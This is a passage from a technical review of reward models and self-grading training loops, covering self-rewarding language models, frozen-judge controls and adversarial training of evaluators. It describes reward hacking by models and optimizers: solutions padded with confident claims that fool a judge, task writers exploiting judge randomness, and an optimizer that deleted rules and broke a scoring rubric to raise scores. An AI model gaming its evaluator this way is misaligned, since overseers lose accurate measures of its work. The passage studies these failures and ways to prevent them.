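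### What ordinary test comparisons miss

For written answers, most of the gains are in accuracy on natural pairs, which can hide a small blind spot, as it can in design problems. If one test pair in 1,000 touched a blind spot and retraining made the reward model get every such pair wrong, its accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) similarly argues that it matters where an evaluator is wrong as well as how often, and that agreement on a fixed dataset doesn't measure how the pairs change during training.

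*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a more direct test, devised by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They optimized answers against one reward model and tracked the scores from both that model and a held-out reference model. The gap between the scores shows how far the optimization is exploiting the first model's errors. Running this test before and after self-training would show whether the reward model had become easier to exploit.

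The studies of self-labels on text used milder tests. He and colleagues used their Gemma reward model to label data for one round of training a language model. The language model scored 2.29 on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark graded by GPT-4, compared with 1.76 when the reward model from before self-training labeled the data. Huang and colleagues ran full reinforcement learning. On the same benchmark, GPT-4 preferred their Llama-3 model in 36% of comparisons with the supervised starting model and preferred the starting model in 29%. Against a model trained with a reward model that had learned from fully labeled data, theirs won 30% and lost 36%. Pace and colleagues also found better answers after reinforcement learning. The self-labels therefore probably improved the reward models for ordinary use. But all three studies kept the language model close to its starting point, so they give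 little evidence about a search as strong as the one that found gibberish.

### Rewards learned from web text

A reward model can also learn without human preferences or labels it generates itself. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut mathematical web pages into openings and continuations, then train the reward model to score each opening's real continuation above the continuations of other openings in the same batch. A batch of 32 provides 992 comparisons. The labels come from outside the model, since the web pages determine which continuation is real, but they don't show which answers people prefer.

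Training on 11 million tokens raised one model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 7.7 points on average and by 16.1 points on mathematics. Accuracy on safety questions rose by 5.4 points, although the training text was about mathematics.

Fan and colleagues also tested stronger selection. Their training loss includes a penalty on large scores, $c\,(s_+^2 + s_-^2)$, where $s_+$ is the score of the real continuation and $s_-$ that of a wrong one. Without this penalty, the benchmark gain in mathematics was slightly higher (16.9 points against 16.4 in the same comparison). But when the reward model trained without it chose among N of a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at a small N, then fell below that of random choice at larger N. With the penalty, accuracy rose with N and leveled off. They suspect that the penalty removes a few spuriously high scores, which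 matter more as N grows. The test went up to N = 32, where the divergence bound is only 2.50, so even mild optimization against a reward model can expose errors that a benchmark misses.

Results from reinforcement learning need a similar check. Fan and colleagues used their reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter language model, whose accuracy on a set of harder mathematics problems rose from 26.8% to 42.0%. The language model's accuracy still rose to 39.9% with a reward model that had the same starting weights but none of their training on web pages. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on what the reward model had learned from those pages.

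## Repeated loops in which a language model grades itself

The reward models in the previous section graded answers that a separate language model had written. A single language model can do both jobs, answering a question under one prompt and grading the answer under another. Training it to write better answers also changes how it grades, because both jobs use the same weights.

### Self-rewarding training

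Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, turned this into a training method. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of grading. A model wrote the gradings, and the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had. Each round then has five steps:

1. Generate new questions with a fixed model.
2. Have the current model write four answers to each question.
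3. Have the same model score each answer out of 5, three times over, and average the scores.
4. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and drop ties.
5. Train on the pairs, then repeat with the new model.

The pairing resembles West-of-N, except that the judge also wrote the answers. Step 5 uses *direct preference optimization*, which trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss from the first section, but replaces each answer's score with the change in its log-probability:

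$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. A larger $\beta$ keeps the new model closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

GPT-4 judged the model's answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.94% of comparisons before training on its own labels, 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. Its grades also came to agree more closely with human rankings. It didn't improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that the method mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

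By these measures the loop was harmless, but it wasn't completely closed, because another model, Claude 2, compared successive versions during training to decide when to stop. GPT-4 may also favor some of the same styles as the judge, which could explain part of the higher win rate.

Later work changed what the model judges. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes one method in which the model also evaluates its own judgments. The paper proposes grading the individual steps of a solution, because existing methods did poorly on mathematics.

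### Measuring a judge on its own answers

The same recipe improves some models and ruins others. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, looked for the reason in how often the model judges its own answers correctly. They call this *self-reward fidelity*:

$$\text{fidelity} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - |o(x,y) - r(x,y)|\,\big]$$

where $r$ is the model's score for an answer $y$ to question $x$, $o$ is an outside evaluator's score, and both lie between 0 and 1. If the scores are simply "good" or "bad", fidelity is the share of answers on which the two agree.

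The answers come from the current model, so fidelity can fall if the judge gets worse or if the answers shift toward a kind it misjudges. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers would detect only a decline in the judge.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from a safety dataset for three rounds, with five answers per question. A good answer directly refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless one without giving dangerous information. Quality was measured as the share of answers that GPT-5, the outside evaluator, accepted.

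With no interference, quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2% and fidelity from 84.8% to 91.1%. When the researchers corrected some of the model's wrong labels, quality reached 95.6%. Wrong self-labels were therefore limiting quality even without interference.

### The frozen-judge control

Zhu and colleagues then made the labels worse by flipping a share of the correct ones. Bad labels would harm any training method, so a fall in quality wouldn't by itself show that the loop amplifies errors. To separate the two effects, they ran each experiment in two branches:

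1. Both branches go through the same first round, with the same questions, answers and flipped labels, and so end it with practically the same model.
2. From then on, nobody flips any labels. In one branch the current model judges its own new answers. In the other, a saved copy of the original model judges them.
3. The model that writes the answers keeps training in both branches.

Any later gap between the branches comes from letting the judge change. The table shows changes in answer quality in percentage points. The first-round figures are the total change over three rounds minus the change after the first round.

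| Correct labels flipped | Fidelity of the first labels | First round, both branches | Later rounds, self-updating judge | Later rounds, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | about 0 |
| 10% | 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | about 0 |
| 15% | 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 80% | 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1% fidelity, the bad labels did almost no immediate harm. Quality then fell by 12.8 points with the self-updating judge and by 0.1 with the frozen one.

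A short calculation suggests why the first round was so mild. Suppose each label is right with probability $f$, independently of the others. Training can only get a good answer and a bad answer in the right order if both labels are right, which has probability $f^2$. It gets them in the wrong order if both labels are wrong, which has probability $(1-f)^2$. Of the pairs that contain one good and one bad answer, the share in the right order is

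$$\frac{f^2}{f^2 + (1-f)^2}$$

This is 87% when $f$ is 0.721, so the pairs still mostly train the model to prefer good answers. It is only 4% when $f$ is 0.17, which amounts to training the model to prefer bad answers. Real errors aren't independent, but the calculation fits the small loss in the first case and the large loss in the second.

The control is the clearest evidence of amplification in a self-grading language model. Because the frozen judge never trained on the flipped labels, the comparison shows that most of the later damage passed through the judge's weights. It doesn't show whether the judge was damaged only in the first round or kept getting worse afterward. A third branch, with the judge frozen just after the first round, could distinguish between these possibilities.

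The exact figures also warrant some caution. The self-updating branch lost 9.2 points in the later rounds at 67.8% fidelity, less than it lost at 72.1%, and some of the study's results come from single runs.

### Collapse without added errors

A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, failed even without flipped labels. Over three ordinary rounds, its quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% and its fidelity from 71.8% to 44.4%. Correcting at least 30% of its wrong labels made it improve instead, though the improvement leveled off after a round or two. The published frozen-judge comparisons cover larger models, so it is less certain how much of this collapse was due to amplification.

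Both Llama models began to fail when the first labels had a fidelity of around 80%, but Zhu and colleagues find that this threshold varies with the model and the task. On general-knowledge questions, for example, the Llama models' fidelity fell over the rounds even without interference, while Qwen-3-4B improved from 62.4% to 69.6%.

A developer can use a few dozen outside labels to estimate fidelity precisely enough to tell a healthy run from one that is failing badly. In a healthy run with a true fidelity of 91.1%, estimates from 32 outside labels averaged 90.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points.

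### How training on answers changes the judge

When a model trains on answers, each small step of size $\eta$ changes its loss as a judge by about

$$-\eta\, \big(g_{\text{judge}} \cdot g_{\text{answer}}\big)$$

where $g_{\text{answer}}$ is the gradient used for training and $g_{\text{judge}}$ is the gradient of the judging loss. If they point in similar directions, learning to answer also improves the judge. If bad labels turn $g_{\text{answer}}$ against $g_{\text{judge}}$, the same step makes the judge worse, and the judge then labels the next round.

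Zhu and colleagues found that the two gradients were mostly aligned when the labels were correct, and opposed when the researchers chose training questions that the model judged badly. Their proof covers only one step, so unlike the stability condition for performative prediction, it doesn't describe where repeated rounds end up.

They tested the explanation by limiting how much training on answers could change the model's judging. Before each round, they found the directions in which changing the weights would alter the model's verdicts on 16 fixed question–answer pairs. They then halved the component of every training update along those directions. With this change, which needs no outside labels, Llama-3.2-3B finished with a quality of 84.4% instead of 45.4%.

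A comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, with questions chosen to mislead the judge, suggests that the choice of directions matters:

| Method | Final quality |
|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding training | 74.5% |
| Weakened updates in random directions | 79.9% |
| Weakened updates in the judge's directions | 85.2% |
| Frozen judge | 87.7% |

Random directions helped too, so some of the benefit comes from restraining training in general. With ordinary questions, where the loop worked well, the frozen judge ended at 91.5%, only slightly below the self-updating judge's 92.2%. Freezing the judge helped a lot when the loop was going wrong.

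### A task writer that exploits the judge

*Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that the judge has to keep training. Its system uses one 7-billion-parameter model in three roles. A task writer makes up factual questions, an answerer researches them in a copy of Wikipedia, and a judge marks each answer right or wrong. The roles take turns training by reinforcement learning.

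The task writer earns the most when the judge's marks are evenly split. If the judge accepts a share $p$ of the attempts at a question, the reward is the entropy

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

which is 0 if the judge accepts all or none of them and reaches its maximum of 1 at $p = 0.5$. The aim is to favor questions that the answerer gets right about half the time. But an unanswerable question also earns the maximum if the judge marks the attempts at random.

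When Sun and colleagues left out the judge's training, by the third cycle the task writer was producing questions that were far too hard or had no answer. The judge's marks on them were close to random, so the task writer's reward rose. The answerer could learn little from such questions, and its accuracy on outside test questions leveled off.

Restoring the judge's training greatly reduced the problem, and test accuracy rose for longer before leveling off. The judge trained on questions and answers from the loop. The researchers describe the target for each answer as the mark the judge had already given it, but they also call the signal rule-based verification. In the third cycle, they added real questions with known right and wrong answers, in an amount equal to 1% of a standard system's training data, and accuracy rose further.

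Training on its own grades could help the judge here because the task writer was exploiting the judge's inconsistency. If training moves the judge from accepting half the attempts at an unanswerable question to accepting 90% of them, the task writer's reward falls from 1 to 0.47, even though the judge is now wrong more often. Reduced inconsistency probably isn't the whole explanation, since the judge also got better at telling correct answers from false ones written by another model.

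### Why the two studies differ

| | Zhu and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Shared, or a saved copy as judge | Shared by all three roles |
| Questions | From a fixed dataset | Written by the model and made harder over time |
| What the judge trains on | Nothing directly; it changes as the answers improve or worsen | Its own earlier marks, later with some real data |
| Sign of failure | GPT-5 accepts fewer answers | Test accuracy stops rising |

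Much of the apparent conflict comes from the word "frozen". Sun and colleagues sometimes use it for the judge they didn't train to judge. But that judge shares weights with the task writer and answerer, so training the model in either role would still have changed it. If so, it was more like Zhu and colleagues' self-updating judge than Zhu's frozen copy, and both studies found problems when a judge changed only as a side effect of other training.

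The changing questions are a real difference, because a frozen judge would be less likely to stay accurate on questions that get harder every cycle. In the healthy safety run, the frozen judge's fidelity stayed at 84.8% for all three rounds, probably because the questions kept coming from the same dataset. Sun and colleagues compared a fixed judge with one that shared the answerer's weights, in a preliminary experiment without the evolving task writer. The shared judge gave somewhat better results, in line with the small advantage that Zhu and colleagues found in their healthy run.

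Other studies report gains from updating the judge. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a task writer, a solver and a judge together, and the judge's accuracy on an outside benchmark for reward models rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. This benchmark, like other fixed test sets, could miss a blind spot in the judge.

In robotics, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a method called RLER that refits a reward model to a robot's own attempts between rounds. On two real tasks, success rates ended 8 to 12 percentage points higher than with the same reward model held fixed. A model that predicts success presumably has to learn from recorded successes and failures, so the labels may come from outside the model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which updating the judge keeps it current with new behavior but, without outside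 grounding, can lead the judge and the generator to settle on the same shortcuts.

### Late collapse in reinforcement learning

A loop can also look harmless for a long time before it fails. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. The reward was the log probability that a judge would reply "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" When the model was its own judge, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a version trained on the true answers.

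When the researchers kept training, the reward continued to rise but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer many times, or included the claim that it was "the only logical conclusion". This is the confident-tone problem from the running example, which here arose without anyone suggesting it.

Freezing the judge didn't reliably help. Before the collapse, the self-updating judge and a frozen copy gave similar results. With two other frozen judges, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3, accuracy peaked and then declined. Averaging the rewards from four judges smoothed early progress, but accuracy still collapsed. In the safety experiment, freezing prevented damage to the judge's weights, but a generator can still learn to produce outputs that a frozen judge overrates.

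Rentschler and Roberts prevented the collapse by putting the true answer in the judge's prompt for a small, random share of the training questions. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the questions and declined only slightly at 1%.

The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few sufficed. Suppose a persuasive phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 on an ordinary question, which adds 0.095 to the reward. On a question where the judge can see the true answer, it might give a correct solution a probability of 0.99 and a wrong one 0.0001, a difference of 9.2 in reward. One such question then counts for as much as 97 ordinary ones. This method preserves that difference because, unlike many reinforcement-learning methods, it doesn't rescale the rewards for each question.

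### More convincing errors

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows that the judge's error can grow while the accuracy of the answers stays the same. A 4-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Training on its own judgments raised the share of its answers that it accepted from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

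If $a$ is the share of correct answers, $F$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $M$ the share of correct answers that it rejects, the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy is

$$(1-a)\,F - a\,M \;\le\; 1-a$$

At 20% accuracy the gap can't exceed 80 points, and it reached about 74. When the model could reason step by step and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was about 9 points. High accuracy therefore limits how far a judge can overstate the results, but only as long as accuracy stays high, and it fell in Rentschler and Roberts's late collapse.

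Zhou also gave the wrong answers to the original judge from before any training. It accepted 65% of those from the untrained model and 89% of those from the trained one. The answers had become more convincing, so a frozen judge would probably have accepted more of them too. Judges from two other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, and 55% of them were accepted by judges from all three families. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap didn't grow and accuracy rose by three points.

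The judge could often have rejected the wrong answers it accepted. It accepted 72% of the wrong answers when its prompt told it to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging.

These results fit a pattern reported in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers. Self-improvement has been strongest where a formal checker or a test can verify the result, and weakest where a model relies on its own assessment.

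### Rising scores without any training

Part of the divergence can arise before any weights change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 edit 23 college application essays. One copy of the model scored an essay and suggested improvements, another rewrote it, and they repeated this five times. Three people, drawn from a group of 23 humanities graduates and teachers, then rated every version by the same rubric without seeing the earlier drafts.

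The model and the human raters gave similar scores to the original essays. After that, the model's scores rose well above the human ones, which changed little and fell in the last round. Human raters saw steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and the human scores were rising by the end.

The shared conversation seems to be the cause. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that was given one essay at a time produced scores close to the human ones, so the model could still judge the essays reasonably well. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when the judge and the editor had the same number of earlier drafts, and statistically insignificant when one had more than the other. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history makes the model misread the rubric in the same way in both roles.

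This can't explain the collapses in training, where the judge normally grades each answer separately. But developers who collect self-labels from long editing sessions may start training with inflated labels.

### A case report from working systems

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running self-improving agents that reviewed contracts and rated software quality. In these loops, an optimizer rewrote an agent's or a judge's instructions and kept the version that scored best, without changing the models' weights.

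Two ordinary software faults turned into worse agents or judges:

- A program that converted human reviewers' comments into labels marked a clause as compliant whenever a certain phrase was missing. One contract lacked required tax clauses but got the label "compliant". The agent correctly reported the omission, and the judge counted this as an error. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.
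- The optimizer replaced a judge's whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained any scores, so the software silently entered a 3 out of 5 for everything. The average distance from the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken instructions until a person noticed.

A judge that always gives the same score can have a lower average error than one that ranks answers correctly. If the reference scores are 2, 3 and 4, always answering 3 gives an average error of 0.67, while a judge that ranks the three perfectly but scores each one point too high has an average error of 1.

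In another case, the optimizer made an agent fill its explanations with terms the judge favored. The share of explanations the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects.

A case report like this can show that a failure is possible and trace how it happened, which is useful because controlled experiments rarely include faulty software. It can't show how common such failures are. Wahi built the systems and selected the incidents, the test suites had only 9 to 100 cases, and the pass rates come from single runs. The report also has no matching loop with a correct label or a working parser, so it doesn't measure amplification as the frozen-judge control does. The tax case also shows that an outside label can be wrong. The reviewers had described the problem properly, but software introduced the error when it converted their comments into labels.

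## Experiments that change who labels the optimized examples

In Zhou's experiment, the wrong answers became more convincing because the judge's approval served as their label. Other researchers also search for inputs that an evaluator scores highly, but they take the label from a fixed rule, the class of the starting point, a second model or a person.

### Labeling every generated example as fake

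The best-known case is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A generator makes pictures, and a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs. The generator trains on the discriminator's input gradient, much as AlignProp's generator trains on a reward model's. Unlike a frozen reward model, the discriminator also trains on the new pictures in every round, with the label "fake" however highly it scored them.

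If the discriminator could set each picture's score separately, the best score would be

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{generated}}(x)}$$

Suppose the discriminator overrates a kind of picture that makes up 1% of real photographs, and the generator has learned to produce it 9% of the time. Training then lowers the discriminator's score for these pictures toward 0.1, and the generator's next updates make them rarer. The score settles at 0.5 when they are equally common among real and generated pictures. If the discriminator labeled the generated pictures itself, these would count as real, and training would raise their score.

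The rule protects the generator better than it protects the evaluator. If the generated pictures match real ones perfectly, the ideal discriminator scores every picture at 0.5, so it no longer measures quality.

Grathwohl and colleagues (2019) applied a similar rule to an ordinary image classifier, with no separate generator. They called the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM. If $f_y(x)$ is the classifier's raw score for class $y$, they treat

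$$S(x) = \log \sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$$

as the log-probability of the picture, up to a constant. During training, they climb $S$ by following its input gradient with some random noise. Besides the usual training on labeled pictures, they then move the weights along

$$\nabla_\theta S(x_{\text{real}}) - \nabla_\theta S(x_{\text{climbed}})$$

The classifier produces its own optimized examples and learns to score them lower. If the optimized pictures are like real ones, the term that raises the scores of real pictures and the term that lowers the scores of optimized ones cancel on average, so realistic examples do no harm. JEM kept most of an ordinary classifier's accuracy and resisted attacks better, though its training was unstable. Conservative objective models follow the same pattern with designs instead of pictures.

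### When the examples labeled as failures are good

A robot can learn from a classifier that estimates from a camera image whether a task is finished. If the classifier is frozen, reinforcement learning may lead the robot to states that the classifier wrongly scores as finished. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (VICE; Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) therefore keeps retraining the classifier. A person supplies the examples of success. The robot trains to reach states that the classifier scores highly, and every state it reaches is labeled a failure in the next round of classifier training.

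The labels are mostly right while the robot rarely succeeds. As it improves, more of its successes get the label "failure". Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured the harm this does in a related method that compares an agent's attempts with an expert's. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time and the expert always does, the ideal discriminator still scores a success at 1/(1 + 0.9), or 0.53, and a failure at 0. But a real discriminator has limited data, and when the agent's and the expert's attempts are both largely successes, it can separate them only by irrelevant details, such as the lighting in the images.

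Żołna and colleagues tested this in a simple grid world where the agent follows instructions such as "go to the yellow key". They used the true reward, which the agent never saw, to remove successful attempts from the discriminator's negative examples. The agent then needed at most a tenth as much experience. The standard method, without this change, solved none of the four levels. Because the true reward isn't normally available, they also proposed making negatives by pairing an attempt with the wrong instruction, since an attempt that succeeds at one instruction, such as picking up a box, almost certainly fails at another.

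Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that the agent's attempts should count as unlabeled, since they are a mixture of successes and failures. If a share $\eta$ of them are successes, one can estimate the failures' part of the loss without knowing which attempts failed:

$$(1-\eta)\,R_{\text{failures}} = R_{\text{all attempts}} - \eta\,R_{\text{successes}}$$

Each $R$ is the average loss from labeling that group as failures, and the expert's demonstrations represent the successes. For example, if $\eta$ is 0.4, the average loss over all attempts is 1.0 and the loss on the demonstrations is 2.0, the failures contribute 1.0 − 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.2. The method beat a strong version of the standard method by a large margin on robot tasks, but it needs a value for $\eta$, which should rise as the agent improves. *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN* (2020) applies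 the same idea to images, so that the discriminator can treat the best generated ones as real and concentrate on the bad ones.

Xu and Denil also use this approach to find where an existing reward model is reliable. They treat the reward model's training states as positive examples and the agent's own states as unlabeled. The agent gets no reward in states where the resulting classifier classifies the reward model as unreliable. This acts as a prior, and like other priors, it can't remove errors close to the original data.

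### Asking a person about the highest scores

Another remedy is to have a person label the examples. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), the robot periodically shows a person the state that its classifier has scored highest since the last question, and asks whether it is a success. Singh and colleagues found that this worked better than asking about the states on which the classifier was least certain, a common strategy for choosing what to label.

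One reason is that a correction moves the weights most when the classifier is confident and wrong, as in the logistic example. Reinforcement learning also doesn't send the robot to the uncertain states, so errors there do less damage.

They tested questions alone (RAQ), VICE alone and the combination (VICE-RAQ) on a real robot arm. The person supplied 80 images of success for each task, then answered 25 to 75 questions, covering at most 0.4% of the robot's steps. The table shows success rates over ten trials.

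| Task | Frozen classifier | RAQ | VICE | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

In VICE-RAQ, the person's answer matters only when it is "yes", which adds the state to the examples of success. A "no" changes nothing because the rule has already labeled the state a failure. The rule thus handles the blind spots, and the person identifies good outcomes that the rule mislabeled. A confirmed state also remains among the failures, but it is one of thousands there, while there are at most 155 successes. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of each, that state will appear in training mostly as a success.

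A small share of outside labels made a large difference, as did the 1% of true answers that nearly prevented a self-grading model's collapse. In both cases, the way the rest of the training was set up made this possible.

### Labels from the starting class

With written answers, one can start the search from a model whose answers are known to be good or bad. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, do this in a method called REFORM, which looks for bad answers that score too high and good answers that score too low:

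1. Train a reward model on human comparisons, then select the 5% of training pairs that it orders most confidently. Earlier work suggests that such pairs influence training the most.
2. Take one language model that gives the kind of answer people preferred, and another trained on reversed preferences.
3. Have the second model write a new answer to each selected prompt. At every step, consider its five likeliest next tokens and favor those that raise the reward.
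4. Have the first model do the same, but favor tokens that lower the reward.
5. Keep a bad answer if it outscores the original preferred answer, and a good answer if it scores below the original rejected one.
6. Label each answer by the model that wrote it, add the corrected pairs to the original data, and train a new reward model from scratch.

Steps 4 and 5 address a gap in ordinary climbing, which never produces examples that the evaluator underrates. In one case, a badly spelled refusal to help with a cyberattack scored −1.2, while an answer that described how to carry one out scored 2.1.

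Pathmanathan and Huang tested the new reward model on answers altered in four ways: padding, capitalized harmful words, repeated harmful words and misspellings. On average, these changes reduced its accuracy less than they reduced the original reward model's, although it did slightly worse with capital letters. It also did better on average than a rival method that trained on about seven times as much data. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. The alterations are fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show whether a new search against the retrained model would find new errors.

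The original human comparisons seem to be essential, because training only on optimized examples can ruin a reward model even when most of the labels are correct. Each selected pair can yield two corrected ones, and adding these enlarged the training data by 10%. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead continued training the old reward model on the corrected pairs alone, its accuracy on the second dataset fell from 68.8% to 51.5%, close to chance.

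The labels sometimes depend on the reward model. Developers can train the "good" language model directly on human comparisons, so that the labels come indirectly from people. But Pathmanathan and Huang's method also lets them skip this training and use the reward model to steer an ordinary language model toward good answers. The reward model is then used both to define what is good and to find its own exceptions, so it partly labels its own examples. If it scores confident falsehoods highly, it could steer the "good" model toward them.

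A human label can cause a similar problem. In one published example, the prompt asks how to steal personal data, and both original answers explain how. The search found a misspelled version that scored 6.0, while the original preferred answer scored 3.4. The correction teaches the reward model to prefer the correctly spelled instructions for stealing data.

### Labels from a second reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model to decide which high-scoring answers are bad. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model by reinforcement learning to maximize

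$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) \quad \text{while keeping} \quad R_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

where $R_1$ is the reward model under attack, $R_2$ is the second one and $T(x)$ is the average score of ordinary answers to the prompt. They set $\lambda$ to around 10, so the search looks for answers that $R_1$ rates above average and $R_2$ rates extremely low.

Researchers attacked three leading reward models and asked people to compare the resulting answers with ordinary ones. An attack succeeded if people disagreed with the reward model's preference, which happened in 79% to 100% of cases. One reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

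For comparison, they also trained a language model on $R_1$ alone, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Those attacks succeeded only 18% to 24% of the time. In a simulated version of the experiment, such answers were often good apart from minor quirks such as excessive formatting. This is mildly encouraging for self-labels, but it is also a reason to label high-scoring answers as bad only when the reward models disagree about them.

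It does so only when disagreement is extreme. The measure of disagreement had almost no correlation with true quality among ordinary answers in the simulation (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among answers from the search.

In each round, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the original comparisons, each with an ordinary answer preferred to an adversarial one, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the same search no longer found successful attacks. Language models trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a conventional one. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, another sign that ordinary test pairs are poor at detecting blind spots. The whole procedure took three times as much computing as standard training.

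The second reward model doesn't have to be very independent of the first. In the simulation, the two models were trained on the same data in a different order, and the attacks still succeeded every time on new prompts. Many of the errors a search exploits therefore seem to arise by chance in a particular training run.

Adv-RM would miss an error that both reward models learned from the data, a limitation Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. For example, two models trained by people who dislike hedging would probably share that bias. Suppose both score a confident false answer at +2. With $\lambda = 10$, the objective is 2 − 10(2) = −18, so the search moves away from that answer. If they score gibberish at +2 and −2, the objective is 2 − 10(−2) = 22, so the search favors it.

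### Keeping the prediction from before the climb

Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues developed for image classifiers, uses the evaluator's own labels and still tends to help. It starts from a natural picture $x$ and finds the small change $r$ that alters the classifier's prediction the most. It then trains the classifier to reduce

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid x+r)\big), \qquad \|r\| \le \epsilon$$

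where the first prediction is held fixed as a soft label. No person labels the picture. Miyato and colleagues used the method to improve classifiers that had labels for only a small part of their training data.

Virtual adversarial training labels the climbed example with the prediction from before the climb, whereas the loop uses the raised score. In the toy example, the evaluator gives the false answer at $(-1, 0)$ a 0.12 probability of being good, and climbing to $(-1, 5)$ raises this to 0.95. Accepting the raised score as a hard label increases the weight on confidence by 0.02. Training the climbed answer toward 0.12 instead lowers that weight by 0.42, nearly as much as the 0.48 from an honest label. This works because the evaluator was right about the starting point, so its earlier prediction can correct its error at the climbed point.

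This works only if the climb doesn't change the correct label. When the neutral answer at $(0, 0)$ climbs without a limit to $(1.2, 0.6)$, it really improves, so keeping its old probability of 0.5 would lower the weight on accuracy by 0.05. The limit $\epsilon$ is meant to keep the old label correct, since a tiny change to a picture rarely changes what it shows. A safe limit is harder to define for text, because changing one word can make a true sentence false. If the evaluator is wrong about the starting point, the method extends that error to nearby examples.

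### Asking people to label synthesized behavior

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced ReQueST, a method in which a person labels the optimized examples. ReQueST trains a generative model of the environment, then uses gradients to synthesize imaginary sequences of actions and their results. It retrains the reward model on the person's labels. The agent doesn't have to act until the reward model is ready, so it can learn about events such as crashes without causing them.

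ReQueST synthesizes four kinds of behavior sequences: those that the reward model scores very high, those that it scores very low, those on which several reward models disagree, and those unlike earlier ones. The high scores expose false positives and the low scores expose false negatives. ReQueST uses likelihood under the generative model as a prior so that people don't have to judge meaningless sequences.

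In a navigation task and a car-racing game, the method learned to recognize unsafe states and corrected exploitable errors in the reward model before the agent was deployed. But the experiments used simulated users who knew the true reward, so the results show what accurate labels on optimized examples can do, not how well tired or biased people would label them.

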